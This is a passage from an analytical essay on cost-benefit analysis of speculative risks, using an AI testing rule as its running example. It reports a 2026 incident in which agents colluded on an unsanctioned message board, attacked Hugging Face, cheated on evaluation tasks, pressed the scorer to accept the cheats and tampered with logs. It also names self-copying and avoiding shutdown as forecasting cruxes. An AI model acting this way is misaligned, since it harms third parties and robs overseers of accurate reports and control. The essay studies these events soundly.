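An analyst also has to decide how extreme a loss to include. Suppose a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss adds $10 billion to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a twentieth as likely, the larger losses add $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds $20 billion. But if each tenfold increase makes the loss only a fifth as likely, the larger losses add $20 billion, $40 billion and so on, and the total has no limit. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme.

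The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people learn about a risk from limited experience. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much consumption people today should give up to provide one extra unit in the future. The answer depends on how poor people might become. If η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much as it is today.

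Weitzman first supposes that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has thin tails. If people know how wide the curve is, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must average over many possible curves, some of them very wide. The average is a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the expected value becomes infinite. It remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

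To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization collapsing. If η is 2, the minimum is 1 percent of today's consumption when civilization is worth 100 times annual consumption per person, and 0.1 percent when it is worth 1,000 times. His "dismal theorem" states that as the assumed value of civilization grows without limit, so does the amount people should give up today, however much data they have.

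The two analysts of the AI rule could agree once they had evidence with a ratio above 20. Under the dismal theorem, no finite amount of data makes the answer independent of what the analyst assumes about the worst case. Weitzman notes that a prior giving very little weight to wide curves would also make the answer finite, but the answer would then depend heavily on that prior.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that were true, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not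 compare policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes do not affect which policy is best.

The theorem also requires a very fat tail. In a simplified version, Nordhaus assumed that the probability density of consumption at a small fraction x of its normal level is proportional to x raised to the power k. (The density is the chance of landing in a narrow band around x, divided by the band's width.) A smaller k means a fatter tail. In this version, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if η is at least k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70 percent. Using k = 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which he considered implausibly high.

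This is some evidence against an infinite answer, but the margin is narrow. Nordhaus's estimates describe the chance of output falling below a given level, and the exponent of the corresponding probability density is one lower. With that correction, η would only have to reach 3 for the answer to be infinite, or about 2.4 using the estimate for the worst disasters. Pindyck puts the reasonable range for η in economics and finance at 1.5 to at least 4. The disasters also struck individual countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, and a global catastrophe would leave no such outside help.

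Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, pointing out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, the moderate results of those models also depend on how they treat extreme cases. Weitzman cared less about the infinity than about the large number that replaces it, which depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail. Nordhaus did not dismiss the concern. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply.

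The AI example also has a cutoff, which limits the loss to $10 trillion. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, the loss at the Transportation Department's rate would be about $116,000 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall from one in 500 to about one in 6 million. The skeptic would then support the rule without any new evidence, unless they thought extinction was far less likely than the smaller catastrophe. Because the department's rate comes from small personal risks, the $116,000 trillion figure mainly shows how much the result depends on the cutoff.

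### Do detailed models only hide the guess?

Economists estimate the harm from carbon emissions with integrated assessment models, which combine climate science with a description of the economy. Pindyck argued in 2013 that these models give an illusion of precision and that a modeler can use them to get "almost any result one desires". Two reasons are the discount rate and the damage function, the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of output. According to Pindyck, modelers have no theory or data for the damage function's shape at high temperatures.

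A simple version of the damage function in Nordhaus's model multiplies output by 1 / (1 + aT²), where T is the warming in degrees Celsius. An equally arbitrary alternative uses T³. If we choose a in each version to give a 3 percent loss at 3 degrees, the first gives a 26 percent loss at 10 degrees and the second gives 53 percent. Measuring the damage at 3 degrees could not show which version was right. The figures for moderate warming have weak support too. Pindyck notes that Nordhaus justified his with a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that took its figures from a survey of such models.

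Modelers often respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that random draws cannot make up for not knowing the equation or the right ranges. If the analyst runs only the T² version, no number of runs will show what the T³ version would produce.

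*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) defends the models as the best tool available. It compares them with five alternatives, including expert judgment, and finds that each alternative fails several of the paper's five criteria. One criterion is that courts should not regard the resulting figure as arbitrary or politically motivated. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) adds that policymakers need a number to evaluate and carry out climate policy. Other defenders say that experts have models in their heads anyway, and that it is better to write them down.

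Needing a number does not make it accurate, so this defense doesn't answer most of Pindyck's criticism. The point about writing models down is stronger. Pindyck could criticize the T² equation because Nordhaus had published it, and an expert who only announced a figure would have given him much less to examine. But an explicit model helps only if its users can understand it, and Pindyck complains that large models are too complicated for most users.

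Pindyck still wants to use numbers, and he proposes asking a range of experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophic outcomes. In his example, output might fall by 10 percent with a probability of 0.2, by 30 percent with a probability of 0.1, or by 50 percent with a probability of 0.05. The expected fall is 7.5 percent, and dividing the present value of avoiding it by the necessary cut in emissions gives a rough carbon price. This method is close to the one-line formula for the AI rule and just as subjective, but a reader can see every guess and test it in a minute. Pindyck compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, so he does not treat ignorance as a reason to wait.

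### Shrinking a shaky estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not act on a high estimate of expected value just because nobody can show that it is too high. In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, he recommends treating the estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior. The result should be closer to the prior when the estimate has a weaker basis.

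If both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow normal distributions, the calculation is simple:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₑ²)

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how much projects of this kind vary, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose the net benefits of past safety rules had a standard deviation of $2 billion a year, and the worried analyst estimates the AI rule's net benefit at $8 billion a year. The table shows the adjusted figure for a well-grounded and a poorly grounded estimate, each under two possible average net benefits of past rules.

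| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted figure if past rules averaged zero | Adjusted figure if past rules averaged −$0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 80% | $6.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
| $10 billion | 4% | $0.3 billion | −$0.2 billion |

The adjustment can even make a larger claim less persuasive than a smaller one, so imagining a bigger disaster doesn't necessarily strengthen an argument. Suppose past rules averaged zero and each estimate's typical error was as large as the estimate. An estimate of $2 billion would shrink to $1 billion, but an estimate of $100 billion would shrink to $40 million.

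A related problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, arises even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a regulator compares ten proposed rules, all with a true net benefit of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1 billion. The highest estimate will average about $1.5 billion, because choosing the highest favors estimates with large upward errors. If analysts understand some proposals better than others, the proposal with the highest estimate will often be one of the least understood. This can happen even if nobody favors a proposal, so an inflated estimate does not prove bad faith. The curse also affects deregulation, since a government that repeals the rules with the largest estimated savings will tend to overestimate what it saves.

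Adjusting every estimate toward a suitable prior corrects the curse, but analysts need to know which prior that is. Coverage Critic (2019) objects that Bayesian corrections replace one hard problem with another. The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. With an average of zero and a standard deviation of $2 billion, it implies that only about one rule in 30,000 has a net benefit above $8 billion. A fat-tailed prior would allow for a few rules worth far more than the rest, so large estimates would shrink less. Someone who thinks that preventing a global catastrophe differs fundamentally from an ordinary safety rule has a reason to choose a fat-tailed prior, but a skeptic can reply that every advocate thinks their own cause is exceptional.

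For vehicle safety, an agency could derive the prior by comparing its old forecasts with later crash counts. AI catastrophe has no completed rules to check, so the analyst must choose the prior by judgment. If the estimate is poorly grounded, as in the second row of the table, lowering the assumed average from zero to −$0.5 billion reverses the verdict.

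## Do analysts end up where they began

Under Bayes' rule, strong enough evidence would lead the worried analyst and the skeptic to the same conclusion about the AI testing rule. Real people may not revise their estimates that way. Researchers have studied whether they do, using forecasting contests, experiments where many people analyzed the same data, and the records of US agencies, whose estimates sometimes change when a new president takes office.

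### Four months of argument about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting events up to two years away. Participants worked alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what others would forecast.

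The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, doubt that participants weighed weak evidence about the distant future as Bayes' rule requires. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because they were unlikely to be embarrassed over a forecast for 2100. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how much long-run risk other participants would report. The overestimate is an error, but the extreme long-run forecasts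 are harder to interpret, because anyone who expects danger only after AI surpasses humans would give a low estimate for the near future and a high one for the century.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The arguments about AI have little bearing on nuclear war, so a general outlook on the world's fragility probably influenced all three estimates.

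The tournament may also have been a poor setting for persuasion. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. A participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of the details by the time it came.

### What would have changed their minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

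| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Even the worried group's small shift was partly due to outside events. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

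The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said that theoretical arguments rarely changed their minds but that real demonstrations would. Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap between the groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

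The institute's example of an informative crux shows why the effect is so small. A skeptic who starts at 1 percent gives the crux a 20 percent chance of happening, and would move to about 3.4 percent if it happened and 0.4 percent if it did not. The crux happening therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would raise the skeptics' final median of 0.12 percent to only about 0.4 percent.

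A skeptic could therefore follow Bayes' rule perfectly, receive the evidence they had asked for, and still estimate a much lower risk than the worried group. No such evidence arrived during the eight weeks, so the lack of change in estimates does not show that anyone was stubborn. A better test is whether people, once the evidence arrives, revise their estimates by roughly the amount they committed to in advance.

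The two groups had different starting points because each had chosen its own reference class before the discussion began. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Still, they agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30 percent.

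The two groups might also have agreed about policy. One skeptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1 percent chance of most people dying and a 25 percent chance. The running example supports this. The skeptics' 0.12 percent, spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, is about one chance in 64,000 a year. The testing rule breaks even at one in 6 million if the catastrophe kills everyone and each life is valued at the Transportation Department's rate. Both groups' medians are well above that, so anyone who rejects the rule has to dispute the value of the loss or the rule's effectiveness.

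In other fields, scientists who work with their rivals do not converge much either, even when they run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of the researchers surveyed said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### Two years of fast progress

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel. *Introducing LEAP* describes the work as a three-year project to track forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Researchers can use the panel to see whether the same people change their estimates as events unfold.

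The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's importance by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. About 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. One level is the distance between electricity and agriculture, and nine months of news would rarely justify a bigger move, so staying within it doesn't necessarily mean they were stubborn.

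It is more worrying that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that forecasters also underestimated progress in the following period, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because they would already have made it. If forecasters repeatedly revise in the same direction, their earlier revisions were probably too small.

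Faster progress need not mean more danger, and the 2023 participants did not consider most questions about AI capabilities to be strong cruxes. But the larger panel linked faster progress to greater risk in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panelists estimated the chance, by 2050, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 1 percent if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and 5 percent if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts have thus committed themselves to a fivefold difference, and researchers can use later surveys to check whether they stick to it.

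The survey also weakens the idea that superforecasters are simply complacent. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 percent.

### Did the Hugging Face attack move anyone?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real demonstration of the kind the skeptics had asked for. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in the same report that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation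 within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The expert panel had answered its catastrophe questions a month earlier, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have repeated them since. In September it instead published forecasts by four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6 percent, three times the experts' 2 percent. But the comparison can't show whether the attack changed anyone's estimate, because the forecasters were different and the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

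The remaining evidence is a handful of public statements. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano was already worried in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

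The skeptics Kapoor and Narayanan also changed their views after the incidents, but only by trusting companies' precautions less, while many AI safety researchers took the incidents as evidence that alignment itself was failing. Better security could fix much of the problem if it lies in the precautions, but a problem with alignment may get worse as the agents become more capable.

These statements are a poor sample, since people who changed their minds have more reason to write about it, and most gave no before-and-after number. Repeating the 2023 exercise would be more informative. The agents broke into another company's systems and coordinated against their instructions, but copying themselves and avoiding shutdown are different abilities, so participants might dispute whether the crux had occurred. If the skeptics accepted that it had, an estimate of around 0.4 percent would be consistent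 with what they had said, while one still at 0.12 percent would be good evidence of stubbornness, even though both would look like "no convergence" in a headline.

### Seventy-three teams, one question

Even with plenty of data, researchers can reach opposite answers. For *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (2022), Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About 25 percent of the results showed a statistically significant negative effect, 17 percent a significant positive one, and the rest no clear effect.

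The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained hardly any of this variation. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues had found something similar in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), in which 29 teams studied whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds of a red card for a darker-skinned player ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for a lighter-skinned one, and the analysts' prior expectations did not explain the spread.

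George Borjas and Breznau later looked more closely at the immigration data in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024). They report that teams who favored immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for social programs, and teams who opposed it tended to find more negative ones. The results differed because the teams chose different statistical models. When participants rated one another's methods, they gave lower marks to teams with strong views in either direction.

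The two findings are compatible, because ideology can shift a group's average without explaining much of the total variation. If two equally large camps differed by half a standard deviation on average, that difference would account for only about 6 percent of the variance in results, and differences within each camp would account for the rest.

An honest regulatory analyst can therefore reach a surprising number through a few ordinary choices, and one with strong views may drift toward a preferred number without inventing anything. The studies apply most directly to inputs with data behind them, such as the effectiveness of the braking device. An analyst estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has even more freedom. But agency analysts, unlike the researchers in these studies, have employers who want a particular answer and opponents preparing to challenge them in court,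 and these two pressures work in opposite directions.

### Does skill with numbers help?

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers reason more fairly about politics. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), they showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. So 75 percent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others. The cream still looks good at first because 223 is the biggest number in the table.

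Other participants saw the same numbers relabelled as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People were more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among people with weak numerical skills and about 45 among those with strong skills. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people used their ability selectively, checking the arithmetic more carefully when they disliked the obvious answer.

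The part about skill has not held up well. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, although Kahan and Ellen Peters responded with a successful replication. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans.

The experiment is only distantly related to regulatory analysis. Members of the public each looked at one table, alone, on a subject that divides American political parties, whereas a regulatory analyst has months to work, along with colleagues and reviewers. The replications provide no strong reason to think that training makes analysts either more biased or immune to bias.

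### Analyses written after the decision

Agency officials who want a rule usually employ the people who analyze it. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence on US and European practice in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008). They found little sign that analysis had substantially improved regulation overall, although it had helped in particular cases. The evidence is limited because nobody can observe the rules that agencies would have written without analysis.

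Timing is part of the problem. Christopher Carrigan and Stuart Shapiro argue in *What's Wrong with the Back of the Envelope?* (2017) that agencies often complete the detailed analysis too late to influence their choice, then use it mainly to defend that choice to OIRA and the courts. They recommend that agencies roughly compare several options before committing to one.

In *The CAIR RIA: Advocacy Dressed Up as Policy Analysis* (2009), the law professor Wendy Wagner concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of its Clean Air Interstate Rule served as advocacy for a policy the agency had already chosen. The rule, issued in 2005, capped pollution from power plants in the eastern United States. The caps resembled those in a bill that the Bush administration had failed to get through Congress. The EPA estimated benefits of about $100 billion a year by 2015 and costs of about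 $3 billion. With benefits so far above costs, tighter caps might have done even more good, but the EPA gave little attention to alternatives in its analysis.

The rule may still have been good, since an analysis can be correct even if it has no effect on the decision. The rule's benefits came mostly from fewer deaths caused by fine particles, which epidemiologists had studied in large populations.

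### The price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, is the clearest example of estimates changing with politics. The table gives the US government's main estimates for a ton emitted in 2020, in approximate 2020 dollars.

| Year of estimate | Administration | Cost per ton | Discount rate | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
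| 2010 | Obama | $32 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2013 | Obama | $53 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2017 | Trump | $7 | 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | Biden | $51 | 3% | worldwide |
| 2023 | Biden | $190 | 2% | worldwide |

In 2013 the government kept its discount rates but replaced its three climate-economy models with newer versions from the same developers. The increase therefore came from academic revisions, though Pindyck's criticism of such models applies equally to the new versions.

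The 2017 change was different because the policy clearly came before the number. The Trump administration used the same models but counted only losses within the United States, which cut the figure to about a seventh. It also presented an alternative at a 7 percent discount rate, which lowered the cost to about $1. Neither step drew on new evidence about the climate. In March 2017 the president had ordered a review of the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limit on power plant emissions, and withdrawn the earlier estimates in the same order. The EPA used the lower figures that October when it proposed to repeal the plan.

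Both administrations had a justification available. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies should focus on effects within the United States and use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Obama's officials had departed from it, arguing that carbon emitted anywhere harms people everywhere and that high rates make little sense over centuries. Whether to count foreigners' losses is a question of values, law and diplomacy that can't be settled with climate data.

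The Biden administration first restored the Obama figure, adjusted for inflation to $51. The EPA's 2023 estimate then combined new science with a lower discount rate. Kevin Rennert and colleagues used a similar method in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (2022) and got about $80 at 3 percent and $185 at 2 percent. Newer models and data therefore account for roughly $30 of the rise from $51 to $185, and the lower discount rate for roughly $100. Some evidence supported the lower rate, since real interest rates had fallen for decades.

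In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the government's estimates again, and in May OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law required it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards based on it. The agency claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion and did not put a price on the additional emissions. Omitting that price has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero, but it gives critics no assumption to dispute.

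Over these sixteen years, each new administration moved the figure in the direction that suited its climate policy. This supports the charge that governments choose inputs to fit their conclusions, at least for inputs that depend on values. But the figure may have changed few decisions. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz, 2015) examined major federal rules from 2008 to 2013 and found that including the figure rarely changed which option ranked highest.

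### When an analysis changed the rule

The method's best-known defenders have run OIRA, the office that reviews these analyses. Cass Sunstein, who headed it from 2009 to 2012, argues in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) that without numbers officials would follow intuition, anecdotes and pressure from interest groups. Richard Revesz headed it from 2023 to early 2025. His book with Michael Livermore, *Retaking Rationality* (2008), accepts that agencies have often used cost-benefit analysis with a bias against regulation, but argues for correcting the biases and keeping the method.

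They argue partly that written assumptions are open to inspection. Anyone could see that the 2017 carbon figure left out foreign losses, and opponents could challenge the omission in court. In 2020 a federal court in California threw out the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, in part because the government's analysis had counted only domestic climate damage. The administration still chose convenient assumptions, but having them in writing helped others challenge the result.

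Analysis has also changed agencies' decisions. In the early 1980s, under a president who had promised less regulation, the EPA considered loosening its limits on lead in gasoline. Its economists then found that the savings from healthier children and less engine damage would be several times the cost of refining gasoline without lead. The agency instead cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by 1986.

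Richard Morgenstern, a former EPA official, collected twelve case studies in *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997). Analysis helped lower the cost of all twelve rules and raise the benefits of five. However, people who had worked on the analyses wrote many of the chapters and may have overstated their own influence. Most of the changes concerned details such as which plants to cover or how long to give them to comply, which analysts can influence even after officials have decided to regulate.

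Of these precedents, ozone depletion most resembles an unprecedented harm. In 1987 the Reagan administration was divided over a treaty to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals, and most of the skin cancers that scientists predicted were decades away. Sunstein credits a favorable analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers with helping to win support for the treaty. The EPA later estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Chemists could test the mechanism in a laboratory, and scientists in Antarctica had already measured the ozone hole. Even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

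## Are the costs of safety rules better known than the benefits?

An agency has to forecast both the costs and the benefits of a safety rule before anyone has complied with it. Costs look easier to forecast because companies can price staff and equipment, and researchers can check the figures afterwards. Critics of speculative risk analysis usually treat the costs as settled and question the benefits. The running example has so far also treated the AI testing rule's cost of $2 billion a year as settled.

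### Forecasts and results

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what the rules cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a more even result from a 2005 review by OMB. Of the 40 rules OMB could compare, the forecast was too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12.

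Richard Morgenstern later led a project that also checked forecasts of benefits. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Presume Much* breaks down the results for the 22 forecasts of benefits.

| | Forecasts | Too high | Close or unclear | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
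| Costs, Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Costs, OMB's 2005 review | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Benefits, Morgenstern's project | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Agencies therefore overestimated benefits about as often as costs. The samples are small, and they overlap because OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Nobody can check the forecasts for rules that agencies dropped. If agencies dropped some rules because they overestimated the costs, the samples understate how often agencies overestimate costs.

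Simpson warns against concluding that agencies exaggerate costs on average. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and an agency forecasts the average, $100 million. The forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the ratio of forecast to actual cost will average 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased. And if rules usually cost little but occasionally cost a great deal, an unbiased forecast will be too high most of the time. Simpson tested 18 rules from four countries with a method that avoids both problems and found no clear bias.

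The individual forecasts were still poor, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to eleven times as much. With errors that large, the AI testing rule could cost anywhere from about $180 million to $9.7 billion a year, and its break-even probability could be from 0.018 to 0.97 percent. The skeptic, at 0.01 percent, would still oppose the rule, and the worried analyst, at 1 percent, would still support it, because the cost, though uncertain, is less uncertain than the probability.

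### Why the forecasts miss

Many rules cost less than expected because they achieved less than expected. An earlier version of the study by Harrington and colleagues, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), describes the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1976 limits on coke oven emissions. Companies spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because they did not fully comply, which also reduced the benefits.

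Companies also find cheaper ways to comply. In 1986 nobody had the technology to produce the coolant HFC-134a commercially, so the EPA left it out when it estimated the cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. From 1991 most new American car air conditioners used it. Officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took precautions and had to destroy three.

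Overestimates of cost may also go uncorrected for longer than underestimates. A company that expects to pay more than the official forecast will tell the agency, but few people have as strong a reason to complain about an overestimate.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, found less of a pattern in 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Companies complied with 10 of the rules differently from how the EPA had expected. For example, the EPA expected railroads to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives within ten years, but they rebuilt only 6 percent. Fraas and colleagues could compare the total cost with the forecast for only three rules. Two forecasts were too high and one was about right, but three rules are too few to support a general conclusion.

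These studies mostly cover what companies spent on compliance. Agencies do not usually estimate how much a rule distracts managers, discourages investment or slows innovation, and they also leave out any innovation it encourages. Estimates of these hidden costs vary widely. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of the steel industry in which each extra dollar of reported pollution spending raised total costs by up to $12. In another study, which covered eleven industries, the increase was only 80 cents because companies saved money elsewhere in production.

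### When the cost depends on how people react

As with AI rules, many of the costs of financial rules come from changes in behavior. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), the Harvard law professor John Coates examines attempts to analyze six financial rules, including capital requirements for banks, the US ban on banks trading for their own profit, and British mortgage reforms. He concludes that analysts cannot yet produce precise, reliable figures for such rules because they have poor data, struggle to separate a rule's effects from everything else, or have to rely on disputed models of the whole economy.

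Estimates of the benefits of bank capital requirements can vary widely. In 2010 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that wrote the requirements, put the loss from a banking crisis at 19 to 158 percent of a year's output, depending on how long the damage lasts. Cutting the annual chance of a crisis by one percentage point would therefore be worth between 0.2 and 1.6 percent of output a year.

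People disagreed about the costs too. The committee calculated that raising banks' capital ratio by one percentage point would reduce output by about 0.1 percent. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, warned that the reforms as a whole would cut output in the United States, the euro area and Japan by about 3 percent within five years. The institute's forecast covered more reforms, but that explains only part of the difference.

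Eric Posner and Glen Weyl had urged financial regulators to use cost-benefit analysis, and they answered Coates in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015). They argue that he confuses whether agencies should do the analysis with how uncertain the figures are, and that he exaggerates how hard it is to find better figures. They see the uncertainty as a reason for more research. In a separate comment, Posner accepted that the existing analyses of the six rules "fall flat".

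More research can improve estimates of both the costs and the benefits of bank capital rules, because banking crises recur and economists can compare many countries. For an AI rule, research can improve estimates of the costs much more than those of the benefits. Researchers can measure how much developers spend on testing and how long it delays them, but they can't collect a record of AI catastrophes.

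In *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, the economist John Cochrane (2014) doubts that requiring formal cost-benefit analysis would lead to better financial rules. He considers the costs of financial regulation vast and its benefits meager, but presents this as his own opinion and writes that the important costs and benefits resist "objective quantification". He explains that a pollution rule governs a simple act such as releasing a chemical, while the effects of a financial rule depend on how people, markets and politicians respond. Cochrane may be right that the costs are vast, but if nobody can quantify them objectively, his view is a subjective judgment, like the estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

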